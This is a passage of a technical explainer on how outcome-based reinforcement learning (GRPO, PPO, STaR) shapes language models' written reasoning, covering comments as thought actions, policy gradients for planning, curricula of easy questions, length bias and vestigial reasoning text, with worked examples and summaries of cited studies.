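The sign `//` divides and drops the remainder. For the multiples of 5 from 10 to 20, the function returns 4 − 1 = 3, which is correct. Having "a - 1" in the comment makes it more likely that the model will write `(a - 1)` in the code. Now suppose the model writes the code first and gets it wrong:

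```python
def count_multiples(a, b, k):
    return b // k - a // k
    # multiples up to b, minus multiples up to a - 1
```

This function returns 4 − 2 = 2. The comment describes the right method, but it came too late to affect the result.

The difference is easy to see in the probabilities. Let $x$ be the question, $m$ the comment and $z$ the code. If the comment comes first, the probability of the code is

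$$P(z\mid x)=\sum_m P(m\mid x)\,P(z\mid x,m),$$

so the comment can raise or lower it. If the code comes first, the model draws it from $P(z\mid x)$ before any comment exists.

A comment can directly help only with code written after it, so a comment partway through a function can still help with the remaining lines. A late comment can also help if it leads the model to rewrite the function. An early comment can mislead the model if it is wrong. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) reports that comments supplied before the code raised success rates only when their content was correct.

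Both general explanations could apply to comments. A comment can store an intermediate conclusion, but so can code. The line `below = (a - 1) // k` would record the same step. A program without comments may therefore already contain written steps, and adding comments might not help much. Comments could also help the model recall facts, because people often put a short description just above the code it describes. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof, the comment about the triple angle identity may have made the right formula more likely on the next line. This explanation plausibly extends the argument by Prystawski and colleagues, but they tested that argument on lists of variables.

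### Thinking as an action

If a step raises the chance of success, training on rewards can reinforce it. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) work out when this happens. They begin with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of learning from rewards. An agent in state $s$ takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1.

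Their "thought MDP" adds a thought state $\tau$ and a set of thought actions. A thought action changes $\tau$ but leaves $s$ unchanged and earns no reward. It can still affect what the agent does next, because the agent chooses actions based on both $s$ and $\tau$. For a language model, they count output as a thought action if it doesn't affect how the response is scored, and as an ordinary action otherwise. By this definition, a comment is a thought action if the program is scored only by running it.

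Let $v_\pi(s,\tau)$ be the reward, after discounting, that the agent can expect from its current way of acting, $\pi$. Let $q_\pi(s,\tau,a)$ be the reward it can expect if it takes the ordinary action $a$ now and then continues as before. If a thought would change $\tau$ to $\tau'$, a round of policy improvement selects the thought when

$$\gamma\,v_\pi(s,\tau') > \max_a q_\pi(s,\tau,a).$$

For thinking to emerge, thinking first and then acting as usual must lead to more reward than any action the agent could take now. This is possible only if the agent already acts better after the thought than before it. Hanna and Corrado conclude that whether thinking emerges depends on the agent's initial policy. They assume that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might think only to delay a penalty.

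In Hanna and Corrado's illustration, an agent stands in a corridor with a goal at one end. It walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent has learned to switch thought states before walking. After ten rounds, it walks straight to the goal without thinking. They prove that, in general, the best possible policy never thinks, because it could take the same ordinary action sooner.

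The proof does not imply that language models will eventually stop writing steps. It assumes that the agent can learn any action for any state, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers may be unable to produce some answers in one pass. It also requires $\gamma$ to be below 1, since without discounting a delay does not reduce the total reward.

To see whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado gave 11 of them 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers. One version of the prompt contained only the sum, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. The other also included steps that replaced the first two numbers with their total, 8599, then 8599 + 4937 with 13536, and so on, until only 20018 + 6850 remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

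| Model | Sum only | With written partial sums |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 6.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.9 | 95.2 |
| Tulu-2-7b | 0.3 | 28.5 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 0.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.0 | 48.8 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 0.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 4.9 | 91.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.5 | 85.2 |

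Every model improved by at least 28 percentage points, far more than the margins of error. But the researchers had supplied the correct partial sums, so the models only had to add the last two numbers. The test shows that correct steps help these models, but it doesn't show that the models would write correct steps themselves. Hanna and Corrado also didn't train any of the models with rewards afterwards.

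The theoretical limits don't explain these results, since adding five numbers is within $\mathrm{TC}^0$. A transformer could in principle do it in one pass, but these models evidently hadn't learned to do so reliably. Written steps can therefore help with problems that are well within the architecture's limits.

Hanna and Corrado did train with rewards, in the much simpler setting of a five-by-five grid. They first trained a small transformer to imitate an agent that output "A" before heading for one corner and "B" before heading for the opposite one. They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order. The pretrained model learned this fastest when it could still output the letters, and it ended up writing "A", walking to the first corner, writing "B" and walking to the second. It could also learn without the letters, because a few moves in one direction made it continue that way,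 but those sequences of moves were harder to discover than a single letter. Models without the pretraining never learned the task, with or without letters.

In the grid experiment, rewards selected a useful thought, but every thought in a longer trace may not be useful. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner's seven-step program, the comment for the unused sum may well have led the model to write the line that computes it, but neither affected the output. Testing whether a particular step helped requires removing or changing it and checking whether the result changes.

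## How a reward on the result reinforces the steps before it

Hanna and Corrado's condition for thinking applies to an idealised agent that can compare all its possible actions. A language model learns only from the rollouts it samples, so what it learns also depends on how often it already writes the useful text. In the simplest case, the model chooses only whether to write a plan before its answer.

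### To plan or not to plan

Let $q$ be the probability that the model writes a plan. Training adjusts a parameter $u$, which sets $q$ through the logistic function:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

As $u$ goes from very negative to very positive values, $q$ goes from near 0 to near 1. The model succeeds with probability $p_1$ after writing a plan and $p_0$ without one. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected reward is

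$$J=q\,p_1+(1-q)\,p_0.$$

The slope of the logistic function is $dq/du=q(1-q)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{du}=q(1-q)(p_1-p_0).$$

Let $u$ be the log-odds that the model writes a plan, and let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy gradient for $u$ is the probability of planning, times the probability of not planning, times the difference in success rate with and without a plan. Training moves $u$ in proportion to this gradient. Suppose the model plans in 5% of its rollouts and succeeds 60% of the time with a plan and 30% without. The gradient is then 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.01425, which is positive, so training makes plans more common.

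Nobody knows $p_1$ and $p_0$ during training, so the algorithm estimates the gradient from samples. It multiplies each rollout's reward by $1-q$ if the model wrote a plan and by $-q$ if it didn't, then averages the results. These factors are the derivatives of the log-probabilities of the two choices. In 1,000 typical rollouts, 50 have plans and 30 of those succeed, which adds 30 × 0.95 = 28.5. The other 950 include 285 successes, which subtract 285 × 0.05 = 14.25. The difference is 14.25, or 0.01425 per rollout. Although fewer than one in ten successes involved a plan, the update makes plans more likely because only one in twenty rollouts had one.

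The reward has no term for plans, so training makes them more common only because $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$. If plans made no difference, the gradient would be zero, and if they did harm, training would make them rarer. The gradient depends on the average effect of the plans the model currently writes, so a model that plans badly could learn to stop planning, even on a task where a good plan would help.

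The gradient also depends on how often the model already plans. At $q=0.5$ it would be 0.075, about five times as large as at 0.05. At $q=0.001$ it would be only 0.0003. If $u$ always moved at a rate proportional to the gradient, reaching $q=0.5$ from 0.001 would take about 40 times as long as from 0.05. An outcome reward can make a rare behavior common, but the model has to produce it at least occasionally, because the gradient is zero if it never does.

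### One score for every token

A real rollout contains hundreds or thousands of choices, and the outcome reward is a single number for all of them. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns that number into an update by comparing several rollouts for the same question. If a group of rollouts earns rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

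GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A positive advantage raises the probabilities of those tokens, and a negative one lowers them.

Suppose a model writes five programs for one question. One passes the tests and earns +1, and the other four earn −1. The mean reward is −0.6, so the correct program is 1.6 above it and the others are 0.4 below. The squared differences add up to 3.2. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 0.894, so the advantages are

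$$\frac{1.6}{0.894}\approx+1.79 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-0.4}{0.894}\approx-0.45.$$

Dividing by 5 instead of 4 when calculating the variance would give advantages of +2 and −0.5. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages as +1 and −1, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation would both be halved.

If the correct program starts with a plan and has a comment about a sum it never uses, the plan, the comment and the line that computes the output all get an advantage of +1.79. If one of the failed programs has a good plan followed by a typing error, the plan gets −0.45. *SAEPO* (2026) notes that the advantage differs between rollouts but not between tokens within a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards, in which each step has a score and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onward, so tokens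 in different steps can get different advantages.

A comment that makes no difference to the result ($p_1=p_0$) gets the same credit as the other steps, but it is as likely to be followed by failure as the alternatives, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out on average. They don't cancel exactly in any one update, so the amount of idle text can drift by chance. It can also rise because the model uses the same parameters for useful and useless comments, so reinforcing the useful ones may encourage both. GRPO's usual objective adds another bias because it divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length.

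If all the rewards in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero, so the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. When He and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning to the cups problem, their models were already right every time and did not change. To get any effect, they had to start with models whose accuracy was well below 100%.

Small groups also make rare text hard to reinforce. With 16 rollouts per question, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, a model that plans in 5% of rollouts will write at least one plan in 56% of groups. A model that plans in one of every thousand rollouts will do so in fewer than 2% of groups.

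### Does GRPO favour correct reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derive a result for GRPO with the same form as the gradient for planning. They divide rollouts into those with a correct chain of thought and those with a faulty or incomplete one. The first kind leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, the second with probability $\beta$, and a fraction $p_c$ of rollouts have correct chains. For large groups, the average advantages approach

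$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct chains}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for the others,}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If correct chains lead to right answers more often and the rewards are not all equal, correct chains have a positive average advantage and become more common.

The same algebra applies to any two kinds of rollout. If we replace correct chains with plans and use the earlier numbers, $\sigma$ is about 0.46, so a rollout with a plan has an average advantage of +0.61 and one without has −0.03. The algebra also applies whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning, so if a model in no-think mode sometimes reasons anyway, and those rollouts score better, GRPO will favour them.

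These are averages, and any particular faulty chain that ends in a right answer still has a positive advantage. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's weighted-sum program was correct although the reasoning before it was full of mistakes, so it would count as a success. Wen and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning as well as the answers when they compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards against its base model. They counted a question as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and a correct chain. The trained model did better for every number of attempts up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the chains, and although the researchers checked its reliability by hand, the result still depends on its judgments.

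*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference model, a fixed model that training penalises the trained model for moving away from. The proof does not show which steps the trained model will use, or whether it can find a method that takes many steps.

### A task that needs many steps

It is less obvious how a reward at the end could teach a long procedure, since no single step is rewarded. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a task simple enough to prove results about. The input is a shuffled list of the links in two separate chains of $n$ numbered points, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point.

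Suppose the chains are 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4, and the starting point is 7. The answer is 5, the end of the chain that contains 7. The model writes one point after another and stops when it writes the end of either chain, 5 or 4. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one, regardless of what the model wrote before it. A guess between the two ends is right half the time.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always solve the chain problem in one step, assuming the same unproven conjecture as for the cups problem. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that any method for solving the chains could be converted into one for the cups problem, so the same limit applies. For any number of layers, there is some chain length and mix of starting points for which accuracy stays a fixed distance below 100%. Allowing a fixed number of written steps doesn't remove the limit.

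If the model can write as many points as it needs, one layer is enough. At each step it finds the link that leaves the current point and writes the point at the other end, so from 7 it writes 1 and then 5. A much less efficient method also works, in which the model usually steps backward, occasionally steps forward and almost never leaves its chain. It might write 3, 7, 1, 7, 3, 7, 1, 5. For any length you choose, some parameters almost always produce a longer response and still earn nearly the full reward. The reward doesn't favour the direct route, so a preference for it has to come from the training process.

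### What the two theorems require

The results about training use a much simplified model:

- It has one attention layer without softmax, the usual function that makes attention weights positive and add up to 1.
- It writes only points, and never the same point twice in a row.
- At the start of training, it steps forward with a somewhat higher probability than backward, and it has at least some fixed probability of switching chains.
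- Training follows the exact expected gradient in continuous time, with no sampling noise.
- Training changes only the attention matrix, which initially treats all points alike. A second matrix, which encodes the two ends of each link, stays fixed.

The third assumption is another form of the requirement that $q$ be above zero, since the model must already take the useful step more often than the opposite one.

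Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that such a model learns the direct route if enough of the training questions are easy. Let a fraction $c$ of the questions start within some fixed number of steps of the end, and let any others start far away, at more than a fixed fraction of the chain's length. After a training time of at most order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2},$$

each step goes forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, on every question, including ones longer than any in training. The proof leaves out questions of middling difficulty, but the researchers think this gap comes from their method, since training worked in experiments that included them.

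The paper also proves that training fails without easy questions. If every question starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's rollouts barely change unless training runs for a time exponential in $n$.

The reason lies in long jumps, moves that change the distance to the end by two or more. Once the model has made one, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the probability of at least one long jump, and $\bar S$ is the success rate without any, the overall success rate is

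$$S=(1-h)\,\bar S+\tfrac12 h.$$

Suppose the model makes a long jump with probability 10% at each step and otherwise moves forward. If it starts three steps from the end, it avoids jumping 72.9% of the time and succeeds 86.5% of the time. If it starts 100 steps away, it almost always jumps at least once, and its success rate is 50.001%. If the probability of a jump falls to 9%, the success rate rises by 1.2 percentage points on the three-step question and by less than 0.003 points on the 100-step question.

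Slightly better steps barely change the result on long questions, where $p_1-p_0$ is close to zero, but they do improve it on short ones. The model applies the same rule at every point in a chain, so what it learns near the end also works far from the end.

### The experiments with chains and equations

Ran-Milo and colleagues first dropped most of the simplifications and trained both matrices of a one-layer model from tiny random values, using sampled rollouts. When the starting points were spread over the whole chain, the model's accuracy was 100% for chains of 4 and 8 points and 99.3% for chains of 12. It took the direct route on 100% of the test questions for chains of 4, 99.3% for chains of 8 and 94.2% for chains of 12. When they trained it on chains of 12 using only starting points within four steps of the end, it solved every test question by the direct route, even from 11 steps away.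 Tiny starting values give a model almost no initial preference for forward steps, so it may not need one on chains this short.

They then trained two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO. Each question listed equations for 15 binary variables, such as $x_5=(x_7+x_{14}) \bmod 2$, in random order and asked for the value of one variable. A question's difficulty was the length of its longest chain of dependent equations, which was 14 in the hardest questions. The table gives each model's accuracy on 1,000 of the hardest questions.

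| Training questions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hardest | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All difficulties, mixed evenly | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Easier questions only, with chains of up to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing between two possible answers gives about 50% accuracy, so models trained only on the hardest questions had learned almost nothing. The model wrote eight responses per question, and if each is a guess, all eight get the same reward in fewer than 1% of groups. GRPO therefore had nonzero advantages to train on in nearly every group, but they mostly reflected which guesses happened to be right.

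Greater variety in the questions could also have explained the gain. To test this, the researchers compared two mixtures with three difficulty levels each. Qwen reached 96.8% accuracy after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. The gain evidently depended on including easy questions rather than on variety alone.

They found the same pattern with a 100-million-parameter model pretrained on worked solutions with two to ten arithmetic operations and tested on problems with 20. It solved 43.2% of them after further training only on problems with 20 operations, and 84.8% after further training on a mixture of 10 to 20. A problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. The "easy" problems here had ten operations, the most the model had seen in pretraining, so an easy question is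 evidently one that the particular model can already get right sometimes.

The Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward for setting problems may help in the same way, because a problem that the model never solves earns nothing.

The equation experiments also support the prediction about direct routes. In one version, the relevant variables formed a single chain. GPT-5.1 classified 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to this version and labeled 98 as tracing the chain back from the requested variable to a known value, then working forward. In a full solution printed for the harder version, Qwen correctly computes 14 values one after another.

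The reasoning in these experiments was prompted, though. The researchers used the prompt to instruct the models to show their reasoning inside tags, started each response with the opening tag, and based part of the reward on the format (steps 2 and 3 on the scale). Only the method inside the tags was left to the model. Both models could already write step-by-step solutions because they had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The experiments are good evidence about which questions allow a reward to select a working method, but much weaker evidence that a reward can produce a method the model didn't already have.

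### When training data mixes short and long solutions

The chain proof starts from a model with a slight preference for useful steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how training text could produce such a preference. Its main task is parity, where the input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product.

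For the input 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, a short solution is the answer, −1. A long solution gives the running product after each number: 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to predict text in which a fraction $p$ of the solutions were long. Learning the running products from examples is easy, but learning to compute the final product in one pass is extremely hard, even though a transformer could in principle do it.

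With lists of 50 numbers and $p=0.25$, the models learned to write long, correct solutions a quarter of the time and short guesses otherwise. The guesses were right half the time, so accuracy was 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% when the researchers sampled responses in the usual way. When they always took the most probable next token, the models wrote only short answers and did no better than chance, even after training on millions of examples.

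The most probable response switches from short to long at $p=1/3$. A long solution always starts with the first number in the list, and a short answer equals that number half the time. After writing that number, the model continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$, so continuing is more probable only when $p>1/3$.

Rewards quickly move the model past this point. Suppose it keeps only its correct solutions and trains on them, a method called STaR. All the long solutions survive but only half of the short ones, so the share of long solutions becomes

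$$p'=\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This doubles the odds $p/(1-p)$ in each round. A share that starts at 25% rises to 40% after one round, which is enough to pass the threshold, and to 57% after two. Starting from 1%, passing it takes six rounds. In general, each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two success rates. The planning example has the same ratio, 0.6/0.3 = 2, so one round of this method would raise the share of plans from 5% to 9.5%.

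In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a small number of reinforcement learning steps, and the length of the most probable response rose from 1 token to 50. The reward had no term for length. Responses grew because the long ones were more often right, which may also partly explain why R1-Zero's responses grew. But when the researchers switched to rewards before the model had learned the long solutions properly, its responses sometimes grew without becoming accurate.

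The accompanying proof covers a series of linear models trained with STaR. Its reward checks the whole written solution, including every running product, so the proof is not purely about outcome rewards. The experiments also tested a reward for the final answer alone. GRPO worked well with this reward, but STaR became unstable when the researchers sampled more randomly.

Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour on harder tasks. They trained a small transformer on five-digit multiplication, with a worked calculation in a quarter of the examples. It got almost nothing right when it always took the most probable token. With GRPO, its accuracy rose rapidly and its responses became longer. With seven-digit numbers and calculations in only 10% of the examples, none of three training runs learned the long form, and reinforcement learning then also failed. This corresponds to the planning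 example with $q = 0$, at least for plans that work.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with the reasoning kept in only 5% of the solutions. GRPO then brought it to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the complete solutions. Early in GRPO training it mostly gave short answers, and later it consistently wrote out reasoning like that in the 5%. With further training it exceeded that accuracy and began writing solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data, probably by drawing on its pretraining. The evidence from MATH, a set of harder competition problems, is less clear because the researchers believe the models had trained heavily on it before release.

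All these models had seen correct long solutions in training, so the long form counts as demonstrated (step 1 on the five-step scale). The reward then made it the models' usual form.

### When the trace has to contain information about the steps

A model could write more steps without writing anything useful about them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) works out when an outcome reward rules this out for models that judge solutions. The model receives a problem and a finished solution. It reasons in writing, labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Only this prediction affects the reward.

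Their bound uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. Mutual information, written $I$, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $D$ be whether the solution's final answer is right, $\mathbf Y$ the true validity of its steps, $Z$ the model's written reasoning, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything. If the model's final prediction is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

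$$I(Z;\mathbf Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid \mathbf Y,R),$$

where $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $P_e$.

The prediction depends only on $R$ and $Z$, so if it is usually correct, $Z$ must supply the information about $D$ that was missing from $R$. This gives the first two terms on the right-hand side. Some of that information may be unrelated to the validity of the steps, but the unrelated part can't exceed the uncertainty about $D$ that remains once the validity of every step is known. Subtracting that uncertainty gives the third term.

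Suppose $R$ gives no information about whether the answer is right, so the first term is 1 bit. If the model makes mistakes 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing which steps are valid leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the answer, the written reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

The inequality is correct, but its assumptions fit a transformer poorly. The problem and the solution together determine whether the answer is right, even when this is hard to work out, so if $R$ preserves everything in them, the first term is zero and the bound is trivial. If $R$ leaves something out, the prediction no longer depends only on $R$ and $Z$, because a transformer can attend to the original text while it writes its verdict. Fan and colleagues test the theory with benchmark scores and don't estimate the entropies. The bound is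 more useful as a guide to when outcome training is likely to work than as a measurement. It also doesn't guarantee that a person could read the information in the trace.

The training worked well in mathematics. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first faulty step in a solution, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's F1 score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100, and the thinking version's rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Fan and colleagues used only 3,200 solutions, with no labels for individual steps. Training the Instruct model to solve problems instead of judging them left its score at 62.8, so general practice at mathematics doesn't explain the gain. Two annotators checked 60 of the Instruct model's judgments. It found the first error in 47 cases and explained it correctly in 38 of those.

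The bound weakens if training doesn't make the final predictions more accurate, as happened when the researchers told the model to give its labels without reasoning first. Its accuracy at predicting the outcome fell by 5.6 points, and its ProcessBench score rose by only 0.7. When the model reasoned first, the two measures rose by 17.6 and 13.9.

It also weakens if the validity of the steps is a poor predictor of the outcome. An agent, a model that uses tools over many turns, can fail because it never ran a necessary search, even if every step it took was valid. On agent tasks, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, and one model got 3.2 points worse on one of the four benchmarks.

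The model must also be able to express its checks as step-by-step reasoning, and it must not have an easier way to predict the outcome. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to have had an easier way, since it quickly became better at predicting whether a solution was right while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A related model that had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures and kept its gains. Shortcuts also matter for models that solve problems themselves. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found that answers came to depend less on the written reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks, often where the model could learn the task just as well without it.

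## Length, idle text and readability under outcome rewards

If two traces reach the same result, an outcome reward gives them the same score, even if one is longer or switches languages halfway through. The length and wording of a trace therefore depend on other parts of training, including details of the algorithm that have little to do with reasoning.

### Dividing by length

R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, and researchers often read such growth as a sign of more advanced reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that part of it may come from a division in GRPO's formula. GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout before it averages over the rollouts. Leaving aside its limits on large updates, it changes the parameters in proportion to

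$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t}),$$

where $o_i$ is rollout $i$, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens and $A_i$ is its advantage. Each token therefore has a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$.

Suppose two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token in the short one gets a weight of −0.01, and each token in the long one gets −0.001, so training discourages each token in the long one only a tenth as strongly. For two right answers of the same lengths with an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001, so training favours the short one.

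To see how this changes behaviour, suppose the model has made a mistake it can't recover from. It can finish after 100 tokens or ramble on to 1,000, and it rambles with probability $q$. The gradient for the log-odds of rambling is

$$q(1-q)(-0.001+0.01)=0.009\,q(1-q),$$

which is positive, although rambling gains nothing. If the model is instead certain to reach the right answer, the sign reverses and training discourages rambling. Wrong answers get longer and right ones get shorter, as long as the model can tell the two situations apart. If it can't, both pushes act on the same choice and tend to cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

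This may be why *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as minor in GRPO, where the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. The paper reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits updates per response instead of per token.

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant such as the maximum response length. If the constant is 1,000, every token in both wrong answers gets a weight of −0.001, and the gradient for rambling is zero. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

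Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew along with the reward under both methods. With GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was barely improving, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on five benchmarks were also much shorter, and its accuracy was similar. But the comparison changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. The researchers compared the two methods only on small models, so it's unclear how much of the growth in R1-Zero's responses came from the bias.

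Other papers report similar results, though some of the evidence is weak. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias and finds that fine-tuning on right and wrong answers together produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on right answers only. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones during GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In *R$^2$PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while right ones stayed at about 212. That comparison used only 100 grade-school problems, so a few long answers could account for the difference.

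### Longer responses without any success

Dividing by response length also affects training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method in which a second network predicts the reward. PPO's formula doesn't include this division, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they checked.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect in PPO, where a longer wrong answer has a smaller average loss per token. PPO usually multiplies the final reward signal by a factor $\lambda$ for each token it passes back through the response. With $\lambda=0.95$, a token 100 places before the end receives 0.6% of the signal. The total over the whole response is about $1/(1-\lambda)=20$ times the final signal, however long the response is. If the signal is −0.5, the total is −10, which averages −0.01 per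 token over 1,000 tokens and −0.001 over 10,000.

To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its reward was always −0.5. Its responses still grew longer as the loss fell, so success can't explain the growth. The effect depends on errors in the second network's predictions, because a perfect prediction of −0.5 would leave no signal to pass back.

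GRPO had the opposite effect on unsolved olympiad problems, where responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero, and the only remaining pressure is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Responses probably shrank because shorter ones incurred less of this penalty.

Fatemi and colleagues dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation of response length under GRPO, because a longer response has more token terms to add up as well as a larger number to divide by. This is true of the loss, but training follows the gradient, in which each token's weight still shrinks with length. Fatemi and colleagues argue instead that a negative advantage makes the model less likely to stop where a wrong answer stopped. However, penalizing a longer wrong answer also makes the model less likely to continue past that point. The two effects would balance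 if every token had the same weight, so their explanation seems to depend on the length-dependent weighting that Liu and colleagues describe.

They also argue that wrong answers first make responses longer, and that the extra text then sometimes leads to a right answer, which the reward reinforces. This could happen, but responses can also grow longer without it. In the parity task that Tsilivis and colleagues studied, long solutions became more common even with STaR, which never trains on wrong answers.

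Responses became shorter when the model could sometimes solve the problems. Fatemi and colleagues used three sets of four competition problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Accuracy rose and responses shortened with both PPO and GRPO. The researchers then used PPO to train two small models on eight problems from MATH. DeepSeek-AI had already fine-tuned both models on R1's outputs.

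| Benchmark | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

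The average accuracy of both models rose slightly, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On the mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points. The researchers also chose checkpoints that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy. Even so, the models kept most of their mathematical accuracy with roughly half the text, which means that much of the original text was unnecessary or could have been condensed.

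Growth in average length is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. Length can grow because longer solutions succeed more often, because the algorithm penalises long failures too lightly, or, as with R1-Zero, because the developers raised the token limit. Measuring length separately for right and wrong answers helps, but it doesn't establish the cause. Before the extra training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on MATH-500 were over three times as long as its right ones. Hard problems could cause both the length and the errors, so the gap doesn't show that writing less would have corrected the wrong answers.

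### Habits that outlive their use

Useless text can become more common by chance, because GRPO gives it the same credit as the useful text around it. Once the model includes a phrase almost every time, it has few rollouts without the phrase to learn from.

A phrase can also start out useful and stop being so. In the earlier planning example, training made plans more common because they doubled the success rate. Suppose the model now plans in 95% of rollouts but has also learned to succeed 90% of the time either way. The gradient is

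$$0.95\times0.05\times(0.9-0.9)=0.$$

The plan no longer helps, but the reward gives the model no reason to drop it.

The LessWrong post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* proposes that many reasoning traces contain leftovers of this kind. Its author suggests asking why a piece of text was correlated with high reward during training, instead of assuming that it helps the model now. The author is fairly confident in the general account but thinks parts could be wrong.

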